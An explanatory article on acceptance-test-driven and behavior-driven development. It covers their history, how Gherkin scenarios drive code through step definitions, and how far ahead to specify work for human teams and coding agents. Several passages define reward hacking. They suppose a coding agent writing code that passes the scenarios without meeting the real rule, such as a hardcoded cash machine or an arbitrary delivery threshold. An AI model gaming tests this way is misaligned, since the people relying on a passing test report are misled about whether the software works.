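# Acceptance-test-driven and behavior-driven development, for human teams and for coding agents

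## What are acceptance-test-driven and behavior-driven development?

Acceptance-test-driven development (ATDD) and behavior-driven development (BDD) are closely related ways of building software. In both, a team first writes concrete examples of what the next small piece of the software should do, then builds that piece and checks it against the examples. The practices took shape between the late 1990s and about 2008, among teams that worked in short cycles and wanted customers, programmers and testers to agree in advance on what they were building.

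Both practices use some older terms. A specification is a statement, of any length, of what software should do. A unit test is a short program that a programmer uses to check one component in isolation. An acceptance test checks, from a user's point of view, whether the software does what the customer asked for. A program can pass every unit test and still fail its acceptance test, because components that work correctly on their own may not combine into what the customer asked for.

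A user story is a brief description of one feature that somebody wants. According to C2 Wiki's *Xp Glossary*, it fits on a note card. The card deliberately leaves out most of the detail. Jeffries, in *Essential XP*, gives a story three aspects: the card, the conversation about it, and the confirmation, which is an acceptance test. An increment is a working addition to the software that users can try. A slice is a small piece of useful behavior that the team specifies and builds before it specifies the next one.

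A scenario is one concrete example of wanted behavior. The cash machine scenario below is reworded from *What's in a Story?* by Dan North, the programmer who named BDD.

```
Scenario: The account holds enough money
  Given an account with a balance of $100
    And a valid card, and a machine with cash in it
  When the account holder asks for $20
  Then the machine pays out $20
    And the balance is $80
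    And the machine gives the card back
```

The Given lines set the starting state, the When line names the event and the Then lines list the expected results, so people call the layout Given-When-Then. The scenario illustrates a general rule, roughly that customers may withdraw any sum up to their balance. One scenario cannot fully specify a rule, so teams write several, for instance one for an account with too little money and another for a disabled card. Once a programmer has written code to connect the scenarios to the software, a computer can run each one and report whether it passes.

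### Customer tests in Extreme Programming

Both practices descend directly from Extreme Programming (XP), a method that Kent Beck, Ron Jeffries and others developed in the late 1990s. An XP team includes a business representative, "the Customer", who sits with the programmers every day and decides what they will build next. Jeffries's *What is Extreme Programming?* describes a team that works in two-week iterations and delivers running software at the end of each. When the Customer presents a feature, they also define one or more automated acceptance tests for it. The feature then counts as either finished or unfinished, and once a test passes, the team keeps it passing. The team reruns the accumulated tests after each change as a regression suite.

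XP programmers also practiced test-driven development (TDD) on their own code. They wrote a small failing test, wrote the code to pass it, and then tidied the code. The customer's tests and the programmers' tests had different authors and purposes.

An early wiki page on the subject, to which Jeffries contributed, has an example from the C3 payroll project. An employee who earns $1,500 every two weeks asks for three periods' vacation pay in advance. The system issues a check for $6,000 in the first period and nothing for the next three. A programmer who had only the phrase "vacation pay in advance" might well have written a program that paid $4,500 or didn't stop the later checks.

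XP teams first called acceptance tests "functional tests". Beck tried "acceptance test" for a couple of days, liked that it stressed the role of the tests and suited customers better, and put it to a poll on the XP mailing list in April 2000. C2 Wiki's *Acceptance Test* records the result, along with doubts about the practice. Panu Kalliokoski asked there whether teams were merely shifting the burden of a big up-front design onto the customer, and how anyone could write a test that fails when a user interface is sloppy and passes when it is clear. Anthony Lauder's account of his own projects partly answers the first question. His customer and programmers kept renegotiating the tests while they worked on the story, so the customer never had to deliver a finished specification. Nobody on the page answers the second, which remains a limit of the method because acceptance tests suit behavior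 that people can state as a definite outcome.

A contributor to C2 Wiki's *Acceptance Tests First* described what was essentially ATDD, without using the name, and reported "a high degree of success" with it on a few projects. The team had the acceptance tests defined and working before it started on a story. Programmers ran the failing test to see what to do first, and used it as a guide to the unit tests they would need.

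### Cunningham's tables

Most customers do not program, so they needed another way to write tests that a computer could run. In 2002, Ward Cunningham introduced one, the Framework for Integrated Test, or Fit. The customer fills in a table in an ordinary document, with inputs in some columns and expected results in others. A programmer writes a "fixture", a piece of code that feeds each row to the software and compares the results. Fit then colors the cells green where the results match and red where they do not. FitNesse, a later tool, added a wiki interface to Fit so that a whole team could edit and run the tables. FitNesse's *The Fit Acceptance Testing Framework* describes this arrangement.

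*Testing Calculations with ColumnFixture Tables* (Mugridge and Cunningham, 2005) gives two examples of what such a table can and cannot settle. The first tests a rule that gives a 5 percent discount on purchases greater than $1,000. For a purchase of exactly $1,000, the table lists an expected discount of zero. The rule is clear, but the software wrongly treats "greater than" as "at least" and gives a $50 discount, so the cell turns red.

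The second rule extends credit to reliable customers of more than 12 months' standing who owe less than $6,000. In one row, the expected result is credit for a customer of exactly 12 months, but the software gives none. Mugridge and Cunningham point out that the software may be right this time, because the test could be wrong or someone may have misstated the rule for that case. Only the people who own the rule can decide which is correct. The same chapter therefore treats the examples as both requirements and tests, but adds that they need general statements of the rule and discussion as well.

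Some people in XP disapproved of ATDD, including Beck, who mentioned it briefly in his 2003 book on TDD and dismissed it as impractical. According to Agile Alliance's *Acceptance Test Driven Development (ATDD)*, it still became accepted practice in 2003 and 2004 because Fit and FitNesse were popular.

### From "test" to "behavior"

According to *Introducing BDD* (North, 2006), BDD began with questions that programmers learning TDD kept asking North: where to start, what to test, how much to test at once, and what to call a test. His first clue to an answer was a colleague's utility called agiledox, which printed the names of test methods as plain sentences. "testFailsForDuplicateCustomers" became "fails for duplicate customers", and programmers who saw the output began to choose names that business people could read. North then began each test name with "should", partly because the word prompts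 people to ask "Should it? Really?" when a test fails.

He concluded that most of the confusion came from the word "test". When he used the word "behavior" instead, several of the questions became easy to answer. A test's name is a sentence describing the next behavior that interests the programmer, and the test covers only what fits in that sentence. At the end of 2003 he started JBehave, a Java testing tool that left out the vocabulary of testing.

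At first this changed only how programmers talked about their own code. In late 2004 North explained the new vocabulary to Chris Matts, a business analyst, who said it was "just like analysis". The two then applied it to requirements. Their company already wrote stories in the form "As a [role], I want [feature], so that [benefit]". North and Matts added the Given-When-Then template for acceptance criteria, the conditions under which everyone would agree that a story was done.

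Fowler (2013), in *Given When Then*, credits the Given-When-Then form to North and Matts, and notes that North gives Ivan Moore much of the credit for the inspiration. Fowler also compares it to older patterns for programmers' tests, including Gerard Meszaros's four phases (setup, exercise, verify, teardown) and Bill Wake's "Arrange, Act, Assert". North and Matts added wording that an analyst or a bank manager could use in a meeting. North reports that on one project, analysts and developers who had been misunderstanding each other understood each other much better within days. This is his own recollection of one team, and he was promoting the method.

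An example written in this form can still be wrong. In the cash machine story that North uses to teach it, the second scenario starts with a balance of $10, has the machine refuse a request for $20, and then expects a balance of $20. This is clearly a mistake, and it is easy to see because the numbers are written out. A program that satisfied the scenario would add $10 to the customer's balance after refusing the withdrawal.

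JBehave needed a Java class for every fragment of a scenario. North followed it with RBehave, for Ruby, where a story and its scenarios formed what North (2007) called an "executable and self-describing requirements document". RBehave later became part of RSpec, a larger Ruby project. According to Wikipedia's *Behavior-driven development*, Aslak Hellesøy created Cucumber in 2008, and it replaced the earlier story framework. Cucumber reads scenarios written as structured plain text, in a format called Gherkin. Many people now mean Cucumber when they speak of BDD, but according to InfoQ's *BDD Tool Cucumber is 10 Years Old* (2018), Hellesøy built it to address ambiguous requirements and misunderstandings, and has said that people who take it for a testing tool are wrong.

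### Three names for much the same thing

Specification by example is a third name in the same family. Cunningham, in *Framework For Integrated Test*, credits the phrase to Martin Fowler. LeSS's *Specification by Example*, part of a guide to running large agile projects, uses it interchangeably with ATDD, and Agile Alliance lists both it and BDD as other names for ATDD. In all three, people with different concerns (what the customer needs, how to build it, what could go wrong) discuss examples before the work starts, then use the agreed examples as both requirement and check. Automation is common but optional, and Agile Alliance describes teams automating the tests only "in some cases".

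Around 2011, there was some disagreement about whether the two names marked a real difference. InfoQ's *BDD* (2011) reported on a debate over whether BDD was simply ATDD done well. In *ATDD vs. BDD, and a potted history of some related stuff*, Keogh (2011) wrote that some people find one wording useful and others find the other useful, "and that's it."

The choice between "scenario" and "acceptance test" may matter. Keogh observed on a mailing list that a business person will more readily respond to "Give me a scenario" than to "Give me an acceptance test". Adzic (2007) had found that business analysts and customers stopped listening as soon as anyone mentioned testing. North considers BDD and TDD the same thing in a team made up only of programmers, and finds BDD useful where programmers have to reach an understanding with everybody else. In *TDD vs BDD*, Wynne calls it a misconception that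 TDD means unit tests and BDD means customer-facing ones, since TDD included acceptance tests as well. These are the impressions of people who shaped or taught the practices, and they agree closely enough that ATDD and BDD can both be defined as writing acceptance tests, or scenarios agreed in conversation, before building the behavior they describe.

ATDD and BDD ask for a precise, checkable specification of only the next slice of work, so that the team can use what it learned from the last one. Some projects instead write the whole specification first, which fixes many decisions before anybody has seen the software run. Others write no specification. A programmer builds something, shows it to the customer and changes it until the customer is content, without recording what they agreed. North has no objection to longer requirements documents as a way of organizing one's thoughts, but he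 objects to passing them on as if they contained all of those thoughts.

### Scenarios and coding agents

In these accounts, the programmer has usually taken part in the conversation and knows a good deal about the product that no scenario mentions. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs programs and works through a software task in many steps. People now give these agents scenarios, as they would a programmer, to specify what to build and to check whether the work is finished. But the agent did not take part in the conversation, so it has only the text and code it can access.

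Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure of success without achieving what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a cash machine program that always pays out $20, reports a balance of $80 and returns the card would pass the scenario above but be useless to a bank. A programmer who has talked to the bank has little reason to write that program, but an agent working to pass tests might write something like it, probably in a less obvious form. The test report would look the same as for a proper cash machine.

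For human teams, a passing scenario was fair evidence that the programmers had understood the request, because they were trying to meet the request and used the scenario to check their work. A coding agent can read the scenario and aim directly at passing it, so it is unclear whether a pass still shows that the agent built the right thing.

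## How does a scenario become a running test, and how does it drive the code?

What a passing test shows depends on how the team arrived at the scenario and on the code that connects the scenario to the software. BDD divides this work into three activities. In discovery, people talk through examples of the behavior they want. In formulation, they turn those examples into scenarios. In automation, programmers write the code that runs the scenarios as tests. In *Effective Behavior Driven Development*, Rose (2026) recommends doing all three, in that order, for each small increment.

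An online shop can serve as the example throughout. The shop charges $5 for delivery, and delivery is free when the customer pays $50 or more for the goods. The team builds this in three slices:

- A customer with a $40 basket pays $5 for delivery.
- A customer with a $60 basket pays nothing for delivery.
- A customer with a $60 basket uses a $15 voucher, which brings the price of the goods down to $45.

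The voucher slice has no delivery charge in it. Teams often leave such things out, because they were thinking about vouchers that day.

### Discovery

Cucumber's *Introducing Example Mapping* (2015) describes a common way to run the discovery conversation. At least a developer, a tester and a product person (the "three amigos") meet for about 25 minutes with colored index cards. They write the user story on a yellow card and each rule they already know on a blue card below it. They write examples of each rule on green cards beneath it. When nobody present can answer a question, they write it on a red card and move on.

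At the shop, the product owner might start with a blue card that reads "free delivery over $50". The tester asks about a basket of exactly $50. The owner wants it to qualify, so the card now reads "$50 or more". The developer asks whether the $50 applies before or after a voucher. The owner says to use the amount the customer pays for the goods, and the card changes again. Then the tester asks whether a customer who sends back half of a $60 order owes $5 for delivery. Nobody knows, so the question goes on a red card. Cucumber advises treating an example with an unclear outcome as a question, and not spending the meeting guessing at the answer.

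The team keeps rules and examples apart because it uses the examples to find and correct the rules. In Cucumber School's *Discovering BDD*, an online course, a fictional team is building a feature that charges users credits when they shout the word "buy". The tester asks what happens to somebody who shouts "I need a buyer for my house". The product owner decides that only the whole word counts, a rule the team hadn't known it needed. The course recommends looking for the rule behind every example, and changing the rules when an example doesn't fit them, because "it's the rules that will go into the code."

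If most of the cards are red, somebody who could answer the questions is probably missing from the room. A long row of blue cards suggests that the story is too big and that some rules could wait for a later slice. At the end, the team takes a thumb vote on whether to start building.

Cucumber also says that some rules are so obvious that they need no examples. The shop's team could reasonably feel this way about "$50 or more" and make no green card for a $50 basket. Everybody at the table would know the answer, but no test would check it. The course is more cautious and warns that rules without examples can mean either a very simple story or a conversation that hasn't gone deep enough.

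### Formulation

In formulation, somebody turns each rough example into a scenario with exact wording. The Cucumber project prefers that the developer and tester do this once the team has a shared vocabulary. The product person then reads the draft and asks whether they would have written it that way. If not, the developer and tester didn't learn from the conversation what the product person knows.

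O'Reilly's *Formalizing Examples into Scenarios*, a chapter from a book on BDD, gives another reason to wait. Writing a scenario requires settling on one set of words, so a team that starts on the wording too early stops exploring before it has considered a wide range of examples.

Teams do not always work this way. *Behaviour Driven Development Scenario Generation with Large Language Models* (Rathnayake, Shahin and Abaei, 2026) illustrates ordinary BDD practice with a quality assurance lead who works out the cases alone from a written story, drafts the scenario and then takes it through several rounds of review. Any misunderstanding then has to be caught in review. The paper also notes that many manually written scenarios cover only the case where nothing goes wrong, and that their wording is often ambiguous.

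The shop's scenarios might look like this in Gherkin:

```
Feature: Checkout

  Rule: Delivery costs $5, and is free when the customer
        pays $50 or more for the goods

    Scenario: A small order
      Given a basket of goods worth $40
      When the customer checks out
      Then the delivery charge is $5

    Scenario: A large order
      Given a basket of goods worth $60
      When the customer checks out
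      Then the delivery charge is $0

  Rule: A voucher reduces the price of the goods

    Scenario: A voucher on a large order
      Given a basket of goods worth $60
      And a voucher for $15
      When the customer checks out
      Then the customer pays $45 for the goods
```

(Gherkin wants each rule on one line. The break in the delivery rule is only there to fit the page.)

The *Gherkin Reference* for Reqnroll, a testing tool similar to Cucumber, recommends three to five steps per scenario and only one When. A Then line should name something that a user or an outside system can observe. "The delivery charge is $5" qualifies because the customer sees it on the bill, but a line about a record in the shop's database would not.

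The Rule lines help human readers and group the scenarios, but the tool does not run them. It can only run the steps.

### Automation

To run the scenarios, programmers write a step definition, a short function with a text pattern attached, for each kind of line. The step definitions below cover the two delivery scenarios and are written in Python for a tool called behave.

```python
from behave import given, when, then
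from shop import Basket

@given('a basket of goods worth ${price:d}')
def step_impl(context, price):
    context.basket = Basket(price)

@when('the customer checks out')
def step_impl(context):
    context.bill = context.basket.check_out()

@then('the delivery charge is ${expected:d}')
def step_impl(context, expected):
    assert context.bill.delivery == expected
```

When the tool reaches the line "Given a basket of goods worth $40", it drops the word "Given" and compares the rest with the patterns for Given steps. The part in curly brackets stands for a whole number, so the line matches the pattern at the top. The tool converts the characters "40" to a number and calls the function with it, and the function creates a basket. The next line checks out the basket and stores the bill. The last line compares the delivery charge on the bill with the 5 in the scenario. The steps share the basket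 and the bill through `context`, an object that the tool supplies.

The $60 scenario needs no new step definitions, because the same patterns match its lines with different numbers. The voucher scenario needs two more, one to add a voucher to the basket and one to check the price of the goods. Its And line comes after a Given, so the tool treats it as another Given.

The tool matches steps to functions by text alone, so the functions above can all have the same name. According to Cucumber's documentation, a step definition belongs to no particular scenario or file, and its pattern alone determines which lines it matches. If no pattern fits a line, Cucumber prints the outline of a suitable function for the programmer to fill in. If two patterns fit, it marks the step as ambiguous. A scenario takes the worst status among its steps, so Cucumber reports a scenario with one undefined step as undefined,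 even if the other steps pass.

The tools differ on whether a step's keyword affects which function it matches. According to behave's API reference, a function for Given steps matches only Given steps. Cucumber and Reqnroll ignore the keyword. Reqnroll's manual warns against using "there is money in my account" as both a Given and a Then, since the tool treats them as the same step. If the only matching function deposits money, the Then line will deposit money and check nothing.

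### A Then step that checks nothing

A step can pass without checking anything. O'Reilly's *Returning Results*, an extract from *The Cucumber Book*, explains that Cucumber counts a step as passed unless its code raises an exception, the signal that a program sends when something goes wrong. In Python, the word `assert` raises one when a comparison turns out false. Suppose the programmer forgets it:

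```python
@then('the delivery charge is ${expected:d}')
def step_impl(context, expected):
    context.bill.delivery == expected
```

Python makes the comparison and discards the result, so the step now passes whether the shop charges $5 or $500. An empty function would also pass, even if the shop had no delivery charge, as long as the Given and When steps ran without an error. Cucumber's documentation warns about this: "Anything besides 'fail' is a pass."

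A scenario can pass without testing any software. The behave tutorial introduces the tool with a scenario whose When step asserts that `True is not False`, and behave reports one scenario and three steps passed. Someone who read only that report could not tell it from a real result. The wording of a scenario does not guarantee that its steps test anything, so reviewing the test means reading the step code as well as the Gherkin.

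The step definitions also determine which part of the software the test covers. The ones above call the checkout code directly, so the scenario would still pass if the web page showed the customer the wrong delivery charge. Programmers can keep the same Gherkin and write steps that operate a real browser instead, so that the test also covers the page.

### Two loops

Rose describes development as one loop inside another. In the outer loop, the team runs a scenario, sees it fail, writes code until it passes, tidies the code and moves to the next scenario. In the inner loop, programmers use TDD, writing small unit tests for each piece of code the scenario needs.

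The shop's team runs the $40 scenario before there is any checkout code. The run stops with an error because Python can't find `Basket`. The error shows only that the code is missing, so a programmer adds a bare `Basket` whose bill has no delivery charge yet. Now the scenario fails at the Then line, on the comparison with 5. behave's *Status Values* lists an unexpected exception as an "error" and a comparison that does not hold as a "failed" step. The failed comparison is more useful because it shows that the test can detect a wrong charge. A Then step without its `assert` would have passed at this point, giving the team a good reason to check it.

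The inner loop starts with a unit test for the calculation:

```python
def test_small_order_pays_for_delivery():
    assert delivery_charge(40) == 5
```

*Test-Driven Development* (Beck, 2002) calls the three steps of TDD "red", "green" and "refactor". The programmer may commit "whatever sins necessary" to make the test pass quickly, and then removes the duplication this created. Beck has programmers write their own tests because they can't wait 20 times a day for somebody else to write one.

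For a calculation this small, the unit test and the scenario check almost the same thing. In a real shop, the $40 scenario might also need code that adds up the prices, looks up the current delivery charge and lays out the bill. Each part would have its own unit tests, and the scenario would pass only when all the parts worked together.

### "Fake it" and "triangulate"

A programmer may make the first unit test pass like this:

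```python
def delivery_charge(paid):
    return 5
```

The function ignores what the customer paid. Beck calls this "fake it" and recommends it as a quick way to get a test passing. The programmer returns a constant, then gradually replaces it with a calculation. O'Reilly's *Green Bar Patterns*, an extract from Beck's book, shows him doing this while building a testing tool. His function first returned the fixed text "1 run, 0 failed". He then replaced the 1 with a count of the tests run, using the passing test to check that he hadn't broken anything.

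The $60 scenario fails against the constant, because the customer should pay nothing and the function still returns 5. Beck's name for using a second example in this way is "triangulate". He takes the word from radio, where two receiving stations a known distance apart can locate a transmitter if each one measures the direction of its signal. A programmer who triangulates leaves the constant alone until a second example makes it untenable, and only then writes something more general:

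```python
def delivery_charge(paid):
    if paid >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Both scenarios now pass. But the number 50 appears in neither of them. The programmer got it from the blue card.

Beck treats these as aids for an unsure programmer. According to *Notes on "Test-Driven Development by Example" by Kent Beck* (2016), which quotes the book at length, he triangulates only when he is "really, really unsure" about the right general form. When he knows what to type, he types it, which he calls "obvious implementation". If a test then fails unexpectedly, he goes back to smaller steps. A programmer with the blue card in hand would probably write the general version of `delivery_charge` at once. The constant is acceptable because the person who wrote it knows it is temporary and roughly what should replace it.

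Without that knowledge, a second example rules out the constant but does not lead to the right rule. This function also passes both scenarios:

```python
def delivery_charge(paid):
    if paid == 40:
        return 5
    return 0
```

Beck's instruction to remove duplication counts against this version, because the 40 in the test appears again in the code. It helps less against a function that makes delivery free from $45, which is just as wrong but repeats no number from the tests. Two bearings can locate a transmitter because radio signals travel in straight lines, but two baskets can determine a delivery rule only if something else limits what the rule could be. For the shop's programmers, the conversation with the product owner provided that limit.

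### The voucher slice and the regression suite

After the two delivery slices, the checkout function might look like this:

```python
def check_out(self):
    return Bill(goods=self.price,
                delivery=delivery_charge(self.price))
```

The shop had no vouchers when the programmer wrote it, so the price of the basket and the amount the customer paid for the goods were the same. The voucher scenario expects the customer to pay $45 for the goods. The smallest change that achieves this is to subtract the voucher from the price of the goods:

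```python
def check_out(self):
    return Bill(goods=self.price - self.voucher,
                delivery=delivery_charge(self.price))
```

The voucher scenario and both delivery scenarios pass, but the program is wrong. It still calculates the delivery charge from the original $60 and delivers for free, while under the rule a customer who pays $45 for the goods owes $5 for delivery. To fix this, the programmer would have to pass the reduced price to `delivery_charge` as well. Nothing in the test report would prompt that change. The programmer would have to remember the rule, or the scenario would need another line, "And the delivery charge is $5".

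After the change, the team runs all three scenarios because the earlier two now form a regression suite. Beck compares tests to the teeth of a ratchet on a well, which hold the bucket in place while the person at the crank rests. If a programmer forgot to set the voucher to zero for customers without one, their checkouts would crash and both delivery scenarios would fail.

Rose says a scenario can fail because nobody has built the behavior yet, the code has a defect, or the scenario is wrong or out of date. If the shop raised its threshold to $75 and the programmers updated the code, the $60 scenario would fail even though the code was correct, and the team would then correct the scenario. Rose calls automated scenarios "living documentation" because every build shows whether they still describe the software. But a build checks only the behavior that the scenarios mention. The voucher scenario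 would pass with either delivery charge, so it would never reveal the missing rule.

### What a finite set of scenarios settles

Each scenario tests one case and checks only the results in its Then lines. The $40 and $60 scenarios rule out a program that charges everyone for delivery, one that charges no one, and one that applies the rule backwards. Many other programs would pass both scenarios. The table shows five of them, with the delivery charge each would give for two other amounts.

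| Delivery is free when the customer pays | $40 | $60 | $50 | $45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 or more (the shop's rule) | $5 | free | free | $5 |
| more than $50 | $5 | free | $5 | $5 |
| $60 or more | $5 | free | $5 | $5 |
| $45 or more | $5 | free | free | free |
| any amount except $40 | $5 | free | free | free |

The programs give different results for the $50 basket. The words "$50 or more" in the rule show which program is correct, whereas running the scenarios again will not show this.

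More scenarios help, especially near the boundary. Suppose that prices are in whole dollars and that delivery becomes free at some single threshold. Any threshold from $41 to $60 passes the two scenarios, which leaves 20 possibilities. Scenarios for $49 and $50 would leave only one. Gherkin has a compact form for this, the Scenario Outline, which runs one scenario once for each row of a table:

```
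Scenario Outline: Delivery charge by price
  Given a basket of goods worth $<price>
  When the customer checks out
  Then the delivery charge is $<charge>

  Examples:
    | price | charge |
    |    40 |      5 |
    |    49 |      5 |
    |    50 |      0 |
    |    60 |      0 |
```

But to choose these rows, the team had to know that the boundary was at $50 and to assume a single threshold, which no set of rows can establish. If baskets can cost any whole number of dollars from 1 to 100, and delivery can be free or not at each amount, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible delivery policies. Two scenarios leave 2⁹⁸, and the four rows above leave 2⁹⁶. People dismiss nearly all of these without thinking because they know that no shop charges for delivery that way. A coding agent that only needs the tests to pass could implement any of them.

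How many tests are enough therefore depends on what else the team knows. Beck's book includes an exercise to write a function that takes the lengths of a triangle's three sides and returns its type. Beck wrote six tests for it, a tester he mentions wrote 65, and a reader who took notes on the book wrote 11. Beck explains that he leaves out a test when his knowledge of the code already gives him confidence. That is sensible for the person who wrote the code, but the six tests are weaker evidence for someone who has only the test report. Beck also names two areas, security and subtle timing problems between parts of a program, where tests alone cannot show that the software meets its goals.

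### Martin's state machines

It might still be possible to check whether a set of scenarios is complete. In *The Truth about BDD* (2008), the programmer Robert C. Martin proposed a way to do this, based on the resemblance between Given-When-Then and a state transition table, which lists the conditions a system can be in, the events that can happen to it and the result of each combination. On his reading, Given is the current state, When is an event and Then is the resulting state. A full set of scenarios would then describe a finite state machine, a system with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

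If a team can list all the states and events, it can also count the combinations, since S states and E events allow at most S × E transitions. Martin's standard example is a subway turnstile. It is either locked or unlocked, and a passenger can either insert a coin or push through, so a complete description needs four scenarios. Martin suggested that a tool could multiply the number of Givens in a requirements document by the number of Whens and find the combinations that nobody had written down. He thought this might solve a persistent problem in BDD and TDD, knowing when you have written enough tests, but as far as he knew, nobody had tried it on business requirements.

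In the shop example, treating every price as a separate state would give far too many states to write out. The team could group the prices into "under $50" and "$50 or more". With checking out as the only event, the $40 and $60 scenarios then cover both combinations of state and event. The description is complete by Martin's count, but the program that gives free delivery from $45 still passes. The count is only as reliable as the grouping, which the team takes from the rule.

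Counting is more useful for finding cases that the team has overlooked. With a voucher, a basket's total can stay under $50, stay at $50 or more, or drop below $50. The shop has a scenario only for the drop, so counting would lead the team to write the other two. It would not reveal that the existing voucher scenario leaves out the delivery charge, because that combination of Given and When is already there. Martin reads a Then as a description of the resulting state, and the shop's voucher scenario describes only part of that state.

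*PICKLES* (Rodríguez and van den Bos, 2026) defines a stricter form of Gherkin that a program can translate into a kind of state machine. A Given becomes a condition that must hold at the start, a When becomes an input from outside, and a Then becomes an observable output. The program joins the machines from all the scenarios into one model, and standard algorithms can then generate new tests from it.

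Rodríguez and van den Bos tried the method on part of a traffic management system from the Dutch company Technolution, which receives reports from sensors along a road and already had Cucumber tests. They report that their method can achieve significantly higher coverage than ordinary BDD from the same set of scenarios. This is a single case study, and the scenarios were not quite the same, because the researchers had to add knowledge of the system that the original tests did not contain. An ordinary scenario would place a faulty sensor at one particular spot, while theirs describes any faulty sensor in the same lane as the critical section and between its two ends. A delivery scenario in this style would replace the $60 basket with "the customer pays $50 or more", and its author would still need the product owner to supply the 50.

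## How much should be specified before each increment?

The shop's team could settle every rule about delivery, vouchers, refunds and gift cards before anyone writes code, settle and build one slice at a time, or build a checkout page from a one-line request and adjust it to the owner's reactions. All three approaches have defenders, and coding agents have changed the arguments for each.

### Specify everything first

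A full specification makes most sense for a change that can't be cut into useful pieces. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes removing a basic assumption from the core of a 717,000-line program that had no tests to judge the result. A coding agent first wrote a specification that listed changes to 110 files. In a series of separate sessions, it then compared the specification with the source code, reported mistakes and rewrote the document. Over 14 rounds it made about 85 corrections, and the list grew to 160 files as it found dependencies that the first draft had missed. The 85 is partly an estimate, because the paper assumes five corrections for each round whose log was lost. The last round found no mistakes, so the specification was final. If the agent had started coding from the first draft, it would have run into the same dependencies in a half-changed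 program.

This worked because the program already existed, so the agent could check the specification against its code. For a new shop, the agent can check the specification only against what the owner can say about it.

For new software, the main argument for specifying more up front is that a coding agent tends to fill gaps without asking. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) gives the example "Add photo sharing to my app", which leaves the agent to choose the file formats, the size limit and who may delete a photo.

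Some evidence also suggests that agents should ask their questions early. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compared agents that finished questioning a client before they coded with agents that could keep asking while they coded. With one model, 30 tasks passed only when the questions came first, and 7 passed only when questions could continue during coding. With another model, the counts were 29 and 3. The paper suggests that agents confuse old assumptions with current ones when answers and code revisions are interleaved. But the client in this test could already state the requirements, so the result is weak evidence about wants that a client discovers only by using the software.

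### Build and react

The best argument for open iteration is that people sometimes learn what they want only by seeing a result. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes an exam-grading application that Weber built with a coding agent, without writing any code by hand. One feature was a report for students who come to review their grades. Its acceptance criteria called for a checkbox for each grading criterion. The agent built exactly that and the tests passed, but the report was wrong because students needed feedback they could read. Weber realized this only after seeing the report on the screen. Two revisions fixed it, and one iteration took minutes. Working out the right specification in advance would have taken longer than building a version and looking at it.

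Weber was the developer, the user and the expert on grading, so someone qualified to judge the work was always at the screen. The shop's programmers would have to find the product owner each time.

Open iteration also leaves little record of what the developer wanted. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that intent stated only in a chat session disappears with the session. Colleagues can't review it, and the next agent can't read it. Six months later, nobody can tell whether free delivery at exactly $50 was intended.

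### What a slice buys

Working in slices combines some of both, and it helps in three ways.

The team learns from each increment before it writes the next scenario. Once customers can see a delivery charge, the owner may find that most of them stop at $45, and may want a message that tells them how much more to spend for free delivery. A specification written in advance would probably not have included that message.

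A mistake also takes less work to fix. Suppose the owner meant $50 before tax and the team understood $50 after tax. If the owner catches this when trying the first slice, the team corrects one rule and one set of scenarios. If the team has already built refunds, gift cards and a loyalty scheme on the same figure, it has to correct those too.

Finally, each slice ends with a yes-or-no check, so the team knows when to stop, whereas in open iteration work stops when somebody feels satisfied.

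A team can check its work without learning much from it. Weber's report, for example, passed its check. If nobody uses the result of a slice before the next one starts, the team has divided up the work but learned only that the code matches the scenarios.

### What slices lose

A team that looks only one slice ahead may choose an architecture that fails at the tenth. Suppose the shop's first nine slices store prices as plain numbers, and the tenth adds sales in other countries. Every price now needs a currency. A programmer who had known about the foreign customers would have stored the currency from the start with almost no extra work. Microsoft's *Diving Into Spec-Driven Development With GitHub Spec Kit* (2025) gives this as a reason to decide before coding, since code is hard to separate from the choices already built into it.

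Some requirements apply across all slices. "Customers can see only their own orders" applies to every page, including pages not yet planned, while a scenario checks one page. Speed can also get worse without any test failing. If each of 20 slices adds a tenth of a second to checkout, customers wait two seconds longer, even though each slice adds only a small part of the delay.

Other rules appear only when features interact, as the voucher and the delivery charge did. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a team that writes scenarios feature by feature has no particular reason to examine any of those pairs.

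One reply from practitioners is to make the first slice a thin version of the whole system, often called a walking skeleton. The shop's skeleton might sell one product at one price, but it would have a real web page, database and payment, and it would run on the server that customers will use. It tests the architecture while there is hardly any code to change. In Weber and colleagues' project, the first deployment to a server ran into four problems that the local tests had not predicted. A skeleton would probably have exposed at least some of them earlier.

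Microsoft's *Agentic-Agile* (2026), an account of one strategist's projects with coding agents, reports a similar lesson. The team did not set up its automated checks as the first story. Quality problems accumulated, and by the time the checks existed, the agents had built on untested assumptions. The team had to reopen and redo features.

When a team is unsure about one technical question, it can run a short investigation, called a spike. For example, a programmer might spend a day writing throwaway code to find out whether the payment company's system responds quickly enough.

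A third reply is to fix a few rules for the whole project and slice everything else. On the first day, Weber wrote down that the grading tool must never accept a score suggested by AI without an action by the teacher. That rule then went into the acceptance criteria of the affected stories, and from there into tests. Another automated test enforced the intended layers of the code. A project can also set a speed limit this way, with a test that fails whenever checkout takes more than two seconds and so catches the slice that crosses the limit.

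These replies work for risks that somebody has already noticed. A skeleton that sells one product in dollars would not have shown the shop that currencies were a risk.

### Spec Kit, Kiro and the return of the written specification

Since 2025, many developers who use coding agents have gone back to writing specifications first, a practice now called spec-driven development. Agarwal and colleagues found spec files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, almost all of them dated from 2025 or later. Part of the reason is that a specification now takes minutes instead of weeks, because an agent can read ordinary prose and draft the document itself.

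In September 2025, GitHub released Spec Kit, a free set of templates and commands that works with many coding agents. Amazon's Kiro is a coding tool with a similar process built in. In both, the agent writes a series of documents, and a person can review each one before the agent starts the next.

| | Spec Kit | Kiro |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | `spec.md`, with user stories in order of priority | `requirements.md`, with user stories |
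| Form of the acceptance criteria | Given-When-Then | WHEN ... THE SYSTEM SHALL ... |
| How to build it | a technical plan, with research notes and data contracts | `design.md` |
| Order of work | `tasks.md` | `tasks.md` |
| Building | everything in one run, or one phase at a time | tasks one by one, or all at once |

Spec Kit also has a "constitution", a file of principles that apply to every later step, such as "all user inputs must be validated". It can cover qualities that slices miss. For a system with strict latency limits or strict legal duties, Kiro's *Feature Specs* recommends starting with the technical design and deriving the requirements from it.

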